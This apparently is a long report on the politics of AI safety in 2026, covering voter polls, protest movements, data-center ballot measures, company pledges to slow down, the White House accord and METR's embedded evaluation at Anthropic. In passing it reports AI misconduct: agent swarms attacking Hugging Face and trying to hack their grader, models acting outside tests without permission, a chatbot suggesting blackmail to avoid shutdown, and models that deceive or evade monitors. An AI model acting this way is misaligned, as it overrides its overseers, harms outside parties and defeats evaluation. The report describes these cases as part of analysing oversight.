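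The charge has some basis. Large and small companies pay about the same to produce a safety report, so reporting rules burden small companies more. Anthropic also presents itself as the careful AI company, and a law requiring care might cost it less than it would cost its rivals.

But the main American bills have mostly exempted small companies. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have applied only to very expensive models, and the draft federal law in June would apply only to developers with very high revenue. The charge would be stronger against a licensing system that covered all developers.

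The big companies also disagree with each other. OpenAI's president helped fund the campaign against Bores, while Anthropic's chief executive helped fund the network that defended him. This split rules out a plot by the whole industry, but Anthropic could still be trying to gain an advantage. Many people who warn about AI, including academics and employees who have resigned, don't profit from regulation.

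Companies can support good rules for selfish reasons. DuPont profited from the limits on CFCs, and the limits still protected the ozone layer. A more useful test than motive is whether a rule would stop companies from doing something dangerous that they want to do. By that test, the most likely form of regulatory capture is a weak federal law that overrides stricter state laws. Such a law would suit a company whether or not its executives had ever warned about extinction. Nick Penniman, who runs the political reform group Issue One, told a *Newsweek* panel that some industry leaders say they want regulation but don't want much of it.

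In Politico's September poll, most voters didn't dismiss the warnings about AI as marketing. But calling them marketing is useful to Republicans who oppose regulation, because it lets them attack big companies at the same time. *Trump understands the real risk is if AI isn't powerful enough* (Doescher, 2026) presents the September debate as Democrats marching "in lockstep" behind the heads of the AI companies while Trump stands up to them.

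### Who is divided?

Republican and Democratic voters differ more in how worried they are than in what they want. The September polls found gaps of more than 20 points between the parties, but even among Republicans, a majority thought AI was developing too quickly. The parties differed little in places that voted in November to restrict data centers, according to the Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily, whom Mills quotes.

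Voters also hadn't decided which party to trust. In an NBC News poll in March, which The Greek Courier (2026) reposted, 20% thought Republicans were better at dealing with AI and 19% thought Democrats were. Both figures were lower than for any other issue in the poll. After the election, Trump's former press secretary Sean Spicer (2026) wrote in *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026* that his party had lost ground on AI safety and should pass a law before 2028. If Republican politicians agree, they may compete with Democrats over AI safety instead of opposing it.

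Republicans and Democrats in Congress are less divided over AI than the news suggests. Newsweek scored members from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster) and found that the parties' averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security. They were far apart only on data centers, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. However, there is also plenty of disagreement within each party, which the averages can hide.

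Among Republicans, Trump and Sacks dismiss alarm about AI, while Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, advertised his lawsuit against OpenAI. The White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Utah state legislator, to drop an AI transparency bill. He refused, and then won a race for the state senate, according to Encode AI. A pro-Trump super PAC attacked Democrats for their links to data centers.

Democrats disagree about how far to go. Some want to block new data centers, but Andrew Mamo, who advised several of the party's campaigns, told the *Newsweek* panel that a national ban would be a mistake because parts of the country want the investment. Winsor (2026), in *‘Smart Republicans Are Terrified’*, found party leaders still reluctant in September to take on the technology companies, although large majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents wanted tougher rules.

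Voters in both parties have mostly supported AI regulation more than their leaders have. Trump's order against state AI laws is the clearest example. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* argues that the order went against public opinion in both Republican and Democratic states.

The deepest division is therefore among AI companies and their investors, and the next deepest is between Trump's circle and most other politicians who have taken a position. Voters are much less divided. But the election may make AI safety more partisan in Congress, because Public First had hoped to build support in both parties and most of the Republicans it backed in close races lost. Supporters of a frontier AI law will have fewer Republican allies than they planned for, and they still need some Republican votes in the Senate to pass one.

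## What changes when most people campaigning on AI risk are not experts?

Campaigns about AI grew a great deal in 2026, largely because people joined them for reasons other than the risk of extinction. Climate groups, unions and residents who oppose data centers near their homes have all taken up the subject, and they have won the biggest victories. Leicht predicted something like this in 2025, warning that the people who started a mass movement would lose control of it. So far, though, the newcomers have mostly campaigned alongside the groups that fear superintelligence, without changing what those groups ask for.

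### The campaigns and their demands

PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, wants governments to halt work on the most advanced AI systems. A few dozen people joined its protest outside Google DeepMind's London office in June 2025. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) reports that campaigners gathered outside Downing Street, the British prime minister's office, in September 2026 after an Anthropic researcher put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) reports that around 1,000 people joined a PauseAI march to the same place on 21 November, while Anadolu Agency's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* reports "hundreds". By either count, turnout had grown quickly from the few dozen of June 2025.

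Experts alone were never likely to hold large protests. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* quotes Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, as saying that people who truly understand the issue "tend to not like protesting".

ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* makes a simpler demand, a ban on developing superintelligence. The group lobbies politicians in private and reaches the public mainly by paying video creators. An episode it sponsored on the science channel SciShow got 1.8 million views, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. Hank Green, the YouTube star behind the channel, said afterwards that he leaned towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". His viewers may well trust him more because he isn't a campaigner.

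Other groups train or fund creators. The Frame Fellowship supports creators for eight weeks on condition that 60% of their posts during the fellowship are about AI's impact on society, which can include its effects on jobs as well as the risk of extinction. The Future of Life Institute has paid for 30 projects and says it plans to spend $100,000 a month. At that rate, it would take about 20 years to match the $25 million that Marc Andreessen gave to the industry's super PAC. The Center for AI Safety's campaign, *#TeamHuman*, has the largest potential audience. It claims creators with over 300 million subscribers, though many people must subscribe to several of them, and asks visitors to sign a call for "a global slowdown through international agreements".

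Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, says that groups that organise people face to face are very underfunded compared with the rest of the field and that new money would be useful within weeks. The article is partly an appeal for donations, since Gates founded one such group and the descriptions of the organisations mostly came from the organisations themselves.

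### Can a movement change its demands?

Leicht's case against a mass movement rests on several independent claims. One is that a movement needs fixed demands, while the policies that would reduce AI risk keep changing. A campaign built around pausing at the level of GPT-4, or around a particular amount of computing power used in training, would be unworkable today. A small group of specialists can quickly drop an outdated proposal, but people who joined a popular movement because of that proposal may see dropping it as a betrayal.

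He compares this with the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united people with very different grievances behind one policy. After the referendum, nobody could transfer that support to another issue. The proposals that the AI safety field does agree on, such as transparency and protection for whistleblowers, are too modest to get people to join street protests.

Organisers reply that supporters don't need to follow the technical detail. Felix de Simone of PauseAI's American branch told Transformer that the group welcomes people with any concern about AI as long as they agree with its proposed solutions. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which researches protest movements, thinks many specialists underestimate how well the public can understand complicated subjects. The residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, who judged recombinant DNA research in 1976 are a good example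 of non-experts who did. Voters can also ask for independent inspection of AI models, just as passengers expect somebody to inspect aircraft. The inspectors can revise their tests every year without voters having to ask for anything new.

The history of the pause campaign also counts against Leicht's expectation of splits and infighting. The open letter of March 2023 asked companies to stop at GPT-4, but they went far past it. Campaigners dropped the threshold and kept asking for a pause, apparently without either problem.

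Leicht's concern is stronger once politicians respond. A legislator has to define superintelligence and decide who can tell when a model is getting close to it, and few people at a rally could judge whether the definition is good. He points out that many policies would satisfy a public that wants AI regulation without making AI much safer. Something similar happened to the nuclear freeze in 1982, when the House narrowly replaced it with a milder resolution that Reagan supported. A movement can reduce this danger if its members trust specialists to tell them which bills are worth supporting, but that requires the specialists and the movement to be willing to talk to each other.

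### How would campaigners know they were winning?

Leicht argues that nobody can see the risk of extinction go down, so a movement has no agreed way to tell which of its demands are working. Road safety campaigners, by contrast, could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could see whether fewer people were dying. Some apparent victories on AI risk may be harmful. If a company keeps a powerful model for its own staff instead of releasing it, the public may feel safer, while the company keeps using the model to build the next one with fewer outsiders watching.

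Organisers haven't really answered this. Rogers says that the climate movement can include people with very different tactics because they all want to slow and reverse global warming. The climate movement can measure its progress by temperature, though, and Rogers is unsure whether the groups worried about AI could ever agree on one goal. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, takes hope from the British campaign against slavery, which overcame powerful economic interests. But people who expect superintelligence soon don't think they have as much time as that campaign needed. Its supporters could see Parliament ban the slave trade in 1807, twenty years after the main campaign committee formed, and ending slavery itself took about three more decades.

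Campaigners can measure progress by counting laws, treaties and independent inspections, which is better than nothing. But these counts measure whether governments are trying, and a weak treaty counts the same as a strong one. The nuclear freeze campaign lost many of its supporters after Reagan softened his rhetoric, years before he signed a treaty that eliminated any missiles. A movement against superintelligence could lose supporters just as easily after a reassuring summit.

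### Do more popular causes take over?

Movement capture is the danger that Leicht's critics and supporters discuss most. A campaign large enough to matter will attract people who care about jobs, the environment, inequality or big technology companies. Those causes have clearer villains and more obvious remedies than loss of control over AI does. When the campaign's founders can't explain what to ask for next, Leicht expects these members to supply the answer.

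Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI, told Transformer that an alliance with broader anti-AI groups would "be overwhelmed by passionate people" who misunderstand the problem. Nguyen gave the example of data centers' water use, where the two sides can't agree on the facts.

Alex McCoy of Humans First thinks the problems behind these popular causes have the same source, a group of billionaires and executives gathering enormous power with nothing to restrain them. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that explains extinction risk to the public, told Transformer that campaigners have to "take side roads to get to the destination". There is some truth in this. Whistleblower protection helps employees who have seen a chatbot harm children as well as those who have seen a model evade its monitors. A company that must pay for any damage its product does has more reason to test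 for every kind of damage. In 2025 parents and musicians helped persuade 99 senators to preserve state AI laws, including laws on catastrophic risk.

But the policies only partly overlap. Copyright payments and deepfake labels would do nothing to slow a race towards superintelligence, and legislators who pass them may feel they have dealt with AI.

### Data centers on the ballot

The elections of 3 November 2026 are the largest test so far of where the public directs its effort. Voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers, 21 of them in Ohio, and the industry lost all but one, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Four Ohio communities banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts of power, and at least five banned data centers outright. One Wisconsin community will now require voter approval for any development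 costing over $450 million. The industry's one win was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews of industrial projects.

Overall, 77% of voters opposed data center development, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026). *The Fight Against Data Centers Is Bringing Americans Together* (Kolhatkar, 2026) cites polls in which opposition rose from 42% to about three-quarters in a year. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that some newly elected governors, including those of Georgia and Maine, want to pause construction statewide.

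Hardly any of this was about superintelligence. Trapnell lists worries about water, electricity, land, noise and pressure on local utilities. Jamil Davis, who organised voters in northern Florida, told Mahoney that people kept bringing up data centers and utility bills. In rural Texas, Ruddock found people angry that politicians were giving tax breaks to data centers while closing schools for lack of money.

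A vaguer unease about AI probably added to these complaints. Bapna, in *Reforming Data Centers and AI for People and Planet*, attributes the backlash partly to how companies build data centers and partly to "growing distrust" of what they power. Residents also complain about noise and bills when they live near warehouses and power stations, but they don't vote three to one against those projects. Still, distrust of AI could be fear of losing a job or dislike of Elon Musk, and nobody has measured how much of it is fear of losing control of AI.

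The bans might still slow frontier AI. A limit of 25 megawatts would keep out the largest training centers, which can use hundreds of megawatts or more, but a developer who loses a vote in one town can usually try the next. Statewide moratoriums in several large states would be harder to avoid. They would apply to every company at once, unlike a company's own pause, and in that respect a campaign about electricity bills could restrain AI development more than a petition about extinction. But the moratoriums would not require anyone to make a model safer. They would also restrict data centers for hospital records as much as those for training dangerous models, help companies that already have enough data centers, and push new ones abroad.

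So the public's energy mostly went to other causes, but this doesn't amount to capture. The data center campaigns began outside the AI safety field. Mahoney traces them to groups in Memphis, Tennessee, that fought pollution from a facility owned by Musk's company xAI, and to a much older struggle over who has to live beside industry. Yoder (2026), in *Climate activists take on a new foe*, describes climate campaigners finding new energy in these local fights while national climate policy stalled. Few of these people would otherwise have protested against superintelligence. The ballot results support Leicht's premise that more attractive causes are close at hand, but not his conclusion that they will displace the original one.

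### What happens when the groups march together?

Joint events are a better test of capture, because each side has to decide what to ask for. On 20 October activists held a "National Walkout to Freeze AI" in 50 American cities and college campuses. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and union leaders had launched the organiser, a nonprofit called Irreplaceable, in August, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026). Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 22 partners. About three work mainly on AI, and the others include the Women's March, a nurses' union and the Sunrise Movement, a climate group.

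All these groups were asking for a pause in AI development, which is what PauseAI wanted in the first place. If capture were under way, the demand should have drifted towards water or wages. The placards were more mixed, and one outside OpenAI's office read "Water For People, Not Data Centers". Only about two dozen people turned up there, so a long list of partners didn't draw a large crowd, at least in San Francisco.

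Campaigners in London kept their causes apart. Two weeks after PauseAI's march in November, Extinction Rebellion and a group called Pull The Plug led hundreds of people along much the same route, from the BBC to Downing Street. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* lists surveillance, misinformation, stolen copyright and environmental damage as grievances, and doesn't mention catastrophic risk. Marchers could sign up for climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student blocs. PauseAI kept other causes from taking over its message that day by not helping to organise the march, but this meant there were two medium-sized marches instead of one larger one.

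Some people see no conflict between the causes. An ordinary citizen's petition on Resistbot, *Push for congressional regulation of AI*, calls for a ban on superintelligence and for oversight of data centers' land, water and energy use. It had 686 signatures. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has brought ControlAI and PauseAI together with teachers, actors, Christian leaders and a conservative family institute. These alliances are only months old, and none has yet had to choose between its members' aims in a negotiation. If Congress offered a national moratorium on data centers in return for dropping rules on frontier models, the nurses and the superintelligence campaigners might disagree about whether to accept.

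### Does organised support look manufactured?

Politicians pay attention to a few thousand callers because they take the calls as a sign of what millions think. Leicht argues that they stop paying attention when the callers turn out to belong to a movement built by wealthy donors. In his view, the Senate dropped its moratorium on state AI laws because the opposition looked genuine. He thinks it helped that PauseAI's contribution was tiny compared with that of Steve Bannon's supporters on the populist right. Officials in the Trump administration were already watching where AI safety money came from, and could use that funding to dismiss people who would have objected without it.

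David Sacks has blamed public hostility to AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". The paid videos lend his claim some support, since viewers who learn that a nonprofit sponsored a warning have a fair reason to discount it. But citizens rather than officials started more than half of the data center measures, and when a town votes 70% for a ban, it is very hard to dismiss the result as a donor's project.

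Keeping the public out also creates distrust. Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, said that outsiders struggle to judge how far to trust the field's stated motives, because raising money and making deals in private look the same as seeking power. Secrecy also no longer keeps AI out of politics, if it ever did. *Should AI safety be a mass movement?*, which leans towards persuading officials instead of voters, concedes that AI had already become political without much effort to involve the public.

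The same essay rightly notes that officials have handled asteroids and biological weapons fairly well with almost no popular demand. But no trillion-dollar industry has a reason to oppose asteroid defense. McCoy starts from that difference and argues that the safety field needs allies who bring votes, because the AI companies will always have more money and Congress will write some kind of AI law whether or not the field takes part.

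Wiblin (2026) argues in *Feel powerless about AI risk?* that only ordinary people can show politicians and journalists what the public thinks about AI. Both groups spend a lot of time on social media, where Wiblin says someone is running large numbers of fake accounts that oppose regulation. Insiders are too few to counter the impression that the public agrees with those accounts, and they can't show what the public thinks by speaking for it. Large majorities already agree that AI is moving too fast, but their governments don't yet believe this will affect how they vote.

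Leicht still recommends public campaigns by narrow groups that can honestly claim to represent somebody, such as young people, artists or workers in one industry. He praises Encode AI for pairing its youth membership with support for laws against child abuse images. McCoy wants something similar, and the two differ mainly on whether such groups should join a single movement with AI safety in its name. The evidence from 2026 somewhat favors separate groups that cooperate on particular bills, since the data center campaigns beat the industry at the polls without being part of an AI safety movement.

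### Do radicals help or hurt the moderates?

In social movement research, a radical flank is the part of a movement that uses more extreme tactics or makes more extreme demands than the rest. It can help moderates by drawing attention to the cause and making them look reasonable by comparison, but it can also discredit the whole movement.

The sociologist Herbert Haines named the effect in the 1980s, after finding that outside donations to moderate American civil rights groups had risen as other groups became more militant. That pattern could have other causes, so later researchers ran experiments. In 2022 Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg described made-up factions of the animal rights and climate movements to 2,772 people. Participants supported a moderate faction more when they also read about one that used extreme tactics, but not when they read about one that only made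 extreme demands.

Research outside the laboratory has found smaller or more mixed effects. Social Change Lab surveyed about 1,400 Britons before and after climate activists from Just Stop Oil disrupted London's main ring road in 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group that hadn't taken part, rose by less than three percentage points. Social Change Lab also credits Insulate Britain, whose roadblocks were deeply unpopular, with drawing attention to home insulation, which allowed moderate groups to make progress on it. But the political scientist Omar Wasow found that violent civil rights protests in the 1960s moved nearby white voters towards the Republicans, perhaps by enough to decide the 1968 presidential election, while peaceful ones moved them towards the Democrats.

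Leicht accepts that radicals can help moderates, but only if the public can tell them apart. He doubts that the public could do this with AI groups, because few people know the organisations and some of the same donors may fund both kinds. The experiments didn't test this, because participants read a clear description of each faction. Television viewers may see a hunger striker outside DeepMind and a researcher who tests models for a government as two people who both think AI will kill everyone.

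Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside the company's headquarters. He had reportedly written online about extinction from AI and had posted 34 messages on the public chat server of PauseAI, a protest group. PauseAI, which does not let members do anything illegal, said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". PauseAI and another protest group, Stop AI, had also condemned violence a few months earlier, after a reported threat led OpenAI to lock down its offices.

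As Leicht had predicted, people in the industry blamed the wider field for the attack. Chris Lehane of OpenAI attributed it to incendiary rhetoric from "doomers". Lasting political damage is hard to find, though. Within two months, the White House had asked companies to submit new models for review, and two members of the House had drafted a bill on frontier AI. Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed officials the week of the attack, and that may have mattered more to them. A second attack, or one that killed someone, could have a very different effect.

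Transformer suggests that organised politics makes violence less likely by giving angry people something else to do. It points out that decades of climate activism have led to few attacks on oil executives. This is plausible but hard to test. Organisations can at least control who speaks for them. The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman to lead its public engagement, then parted with him about two weeks later when clips surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would want to shut down AI development.

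### Do newcomers make the arguments worse?

Public claims about AI risk can become less careful, because a large audience rewards claims that specialists would qualify. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, told The Philadelphia Inquirer about his video on an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot had suggested it could use blackmail to avoid a shutdown. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in the research paper, and then it got 10 million views. Creators who learn this lesson will look for the most frightening line in every paper, and their viewers won't see how the researchers qualified it.

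According to *Should AI safety be a mass movement?*, this kind of pressure is likely to make public debate less honest than debate among officials. Leicht told Transformer that there was "a huge epistemic gap" between insiders and everyone else, and that he had no solution.

The small group had faults of its own. A survey about two years ago asked 17 prominent people in AI safety what mistakes the field was making, and they mainly complained that its arguments were too theoretical and that it was too insular. At the San Francisco protest in March 2026, nearly everyone was white and most were men, while a 2025 Seismic report found that women were more than twice as concerned about AI as men. Akshyae Singh, who grew up in India and co-founded the Frame Fellowship, doubts that a field without people like him would find solutions that benefit those people.

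Representation matters for fairness, but also because people with similar training and friends tend to make the same mistakes. For years most of the field assumed that the public wouldn't listen, which MIRI's leaders later found to be wrong. The field may also have trusted AI companies too much. De Simone, who used to work on environmental policy, says that climate campaigners learned decades ago not to let industry set the narrative, while some people in AI safety still sort AI companies into good guys and bad guys. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, sees a risk that many in the movement are "too cozy with AI companies". Nurses or union organisers who have no friends at companies like Anthropic are less likely to have that problem.

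Newcomers can correct such mistakes only if someone weighs what they say. The Cambridge board spent months questioning scientists on both sides. Nothing similar happens when a video spreads, and marching or signing a petition gives people no way to find out that they are wrong about water use. Some questions, such as whether a test would detect a model that was hiding its abilities, need specialists however large the movement gets. But a researcher's training gives no special authority to decide how much risk a company may impose on everyone else.

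## Did the surge of concern in September 2026 make AI companies slow down?

AI companies slowed down a little after September 2026, mostly one at a time and on terms they set themselves. By early December, Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and outside evaluators had worked in its offices. The only commitment the companies had made together was a one-page pledge with no legal force. Some of this had begun before the public took much interest.

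### What insiders wanted by August

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July statement by AI company employees, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" that would make it possible to pace automated AI research. The statement's website lists 1,171 names, but press counts range from 1,134 to more than 1,300.

Some of the signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, already had the power to slow a company down. John Schulman, chief scientist of a smaller company, Thinking Machines, commented that he hoped AI companies would start designing ways to slow down before the government got involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI explained in another comment why they hadn't, writing that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

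Amodei was already impatient with politicians in June. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions facing AI to Treebeard, the character in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree.

Some companies had also begun to slow down. In August, OpenAI said it would slow work on its newest model, Astra, because of what the model might do in cyberattacks (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated how their models had acted outside their tests without permission. But on 28 August OpenAI began training a model it described as significantly more powerful than Astra.

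### From a resignation to nine hours of agreement

Jacob Coxon resigned publicly early in the week of 7 September, after three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Coxon said that OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", and that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they thought no rival would be as careful.

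Senior colleagues then agreed in public. Evan Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within a decade. Samuel Marks, who leads another of the company's safety teams, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. Marks said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. The race models predict roughly this behavior when competitors are moderately frightened.

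On Saturday 12 September (Eastern time), the heads of the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to the times Berkowitz gives.

- 10 am: Amodei published a 3,800-word essay calling for companies to slow down.
- 11 am: Elon Musk, whose AI company is now called SpaceXAI, wrote that "Dario is right". Musk had stayed out of the industry's earlier joint appeals.
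- 12:30 pm: Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed "that we need to pace the frontier".
- 7 pm: Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, wrote that the essay pointed in the right direction, though "the details need working through".

Posting a sentence of agreement takes little effort, and Anthropic is a large customer of Musk's data centers. Altman appeared to make a bigger sacrifice. In an interview released the same day, he said OpenAI wouldn't sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. But Nolan had reported three days earlier that OpenAI's timetable was already slipping towards 2027. By the end of the month, the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors instead (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

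### What Amodei proposed

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down, and neither is public opinion. One is that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The other is the incident in July when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to hack the system that was grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. (An executive who was responding to public anger would probably give technical reasons too, so the essay can't settle what prompted it.)

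The plan has three steps.

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
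3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators. Amodei calls them the key to verifying any promise to slow down. Starting with them is sensible, because a company has little reason to trust a rival whose training runs it can't see. The essay cites banking as a precedent, since government supervisors sometimes work inside a bank. But those supervisors belong to agencies that can punish the bank, while Amodei describes the evaluators' job as watching and reporting.

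Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the technical case for having outside evaluators work inside AI companies. Outsiders used to test a model shortly before its release, but the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier, during development. A model that a company uses only internally can do damage months before any outsider would normally see it. Apollo was preparing to offer this service itself, but the argument holds up well without relying on Apollo's word.

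The essay distinguishes pacing from halting. Amodei thought the 2023 call for a pause had made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. Now that models can deceive and hack, he thought "even an extra year or two" spent studying them could greatly reduce the risk. His estimate gives a rough standard for judging what Anthropic did afterwards.

### Why no company would go far alone

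A company that slows down alone risks losing customers, investors and staff to those that don't. According to Berkowitz, Anthropic had gone back and forth on whether slowing down alone was worthwhile. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) notes that much of the recent progress came from competition, with the approval of a White House that didn't want to lose its lead over China. Amodei also thought American companies could safely slow down only as much as that lead allowed.

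Amodei asked Washington for an antitrust waiver so that competitors could coordinate on safety, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026). He had some reason to worry about antitrust law, because American courts usually treat an agreement between rivals to limit what they produce as illegal, even if the rivals meant well. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding on the ground that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court refused to accept that competition itself could be too dangerous.

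Companies could fairly easily defend an agreement on how to test models under antitrust law, since they would still compete, but an agreement to postpone training runs would look much more like restricting output. A promise from the Justice Department not to prosecute would only partly help, because states and private companies can also sue. A reliable antitrust waiver would therefore probably need an act of Congress.

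But antitrust law doesn't stop a company from slowing down on its own, or stop rivals from jointly asking Congress for a law that would slow them all. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an exemption before working on safety. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that, days before Amodei's essay, OpenAI had said it would work with other companies with or without government support, and would back international rules on when development should slow or stop. Antitrust law is therefore a good explanation for why the companies made no private agreement to slow down, but a poor one for why they didn't take other steps.

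### Trump's answer and Sacks's dare

President Trump rejected the idea the next day, telling reporters at his resort in Ireland that "whoever wins with AI wins". He said there could be guardrails, but blamed "negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen". Without his support, neither a waiver nor a federal limit on the speed of AI development was likely soon.

David Sacks had already dared OpenAI and Anthropic late on Saturday night to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, it would prove their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop".

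Refusing to slow down alone doesn't show that a company's concern is insincere, because even a frightened company may refuse if it doesn't trust its rivals to slow down too. It is more reasonable to test sincerity with smaller measures, such as letting evaluators in or waiting a few weeks before a training run. These wouldn't let a rival take over the market, so a company that refused even them would deserve suspicion.

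Others in the industry opposed a coordinated slowdown, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, though Meta's chief scientist had signed the July statement. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya complained that Amodei was arguing for ending open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, sixteen days after dismissing the warnings in Ireland, Trump hosted the signing of a one-page safety pact, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord, which calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members.

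Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Kanchwala reports in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that it creates no legally binding rules. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving it legal force. Basu summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*", which is close to the opposite of slowing down. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety, and he credited Trump for this.

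The accord got Meta to accept outside auditing in principle, two weeks after Zuckerberg had publicly opposed a coordinated slowdown. A statement by the most worried companies could not have done that. All six companies are now on record as supporting outside evaluators, which Congress or a later president could point to when seeking binding rules. But a company that ignored the accord would face only embarrassment.

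That same day, OpenAI presented new products meant to make AI more independent. While Altman was on stage, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

### Outsiders inside Anthropic

Anthropic kept its promise about evaluators fairly quickly. On 18 September it announced a partnership with Accenture, a consulting firm, in which each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of evaluation (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Anthropic's share would come to about $200 million a year, roughly what philanthropists and government institutes together had been spending on AI safety. If the two companies spend the money, the partnership is the clearest sign that the autumn's alarm brought in new funding.

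A weakness of the arrangement is that Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it, and Accenture earns money partly by helping businesses adopt AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic also acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

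METR is a more independent case. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started receiving employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six team members had company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. METR took no payment except free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

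METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, estimates that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the rate of improvement on the main benchmark index since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of doing the analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI's own contribution to the research accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

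The figures in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) can't show whether anything changed in September, because they describe about a year of progress, most of which came before Amodei's essay. The headline may suggest that Anthropic sped up after promising to slow down, but the figures don't support that conclusion. They do show that development was already fast, and they support the essay's first reason for concern, that AI was speeding up its own development.

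Readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers go faster. That worry is reasonable given Armstrong and colleagues' race model, but a company that only wanted to protect its trade secrets would give the same reason. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

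The evaluators were willing to disagree with Anthropic, their host. Anthropic's August risk report had discussed the danger of AI automating the company's research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Before 2026, an outsider would seldom have known enough to make such a judgment about a frontier company. But nobody outside Anthropic had the authority to act on METR's warning.

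### What had slowed down by December

Anthropic didn't appear to slow down in November. It released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two versions of a new model, on 9 November. Ten days later it raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, after warning investors in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

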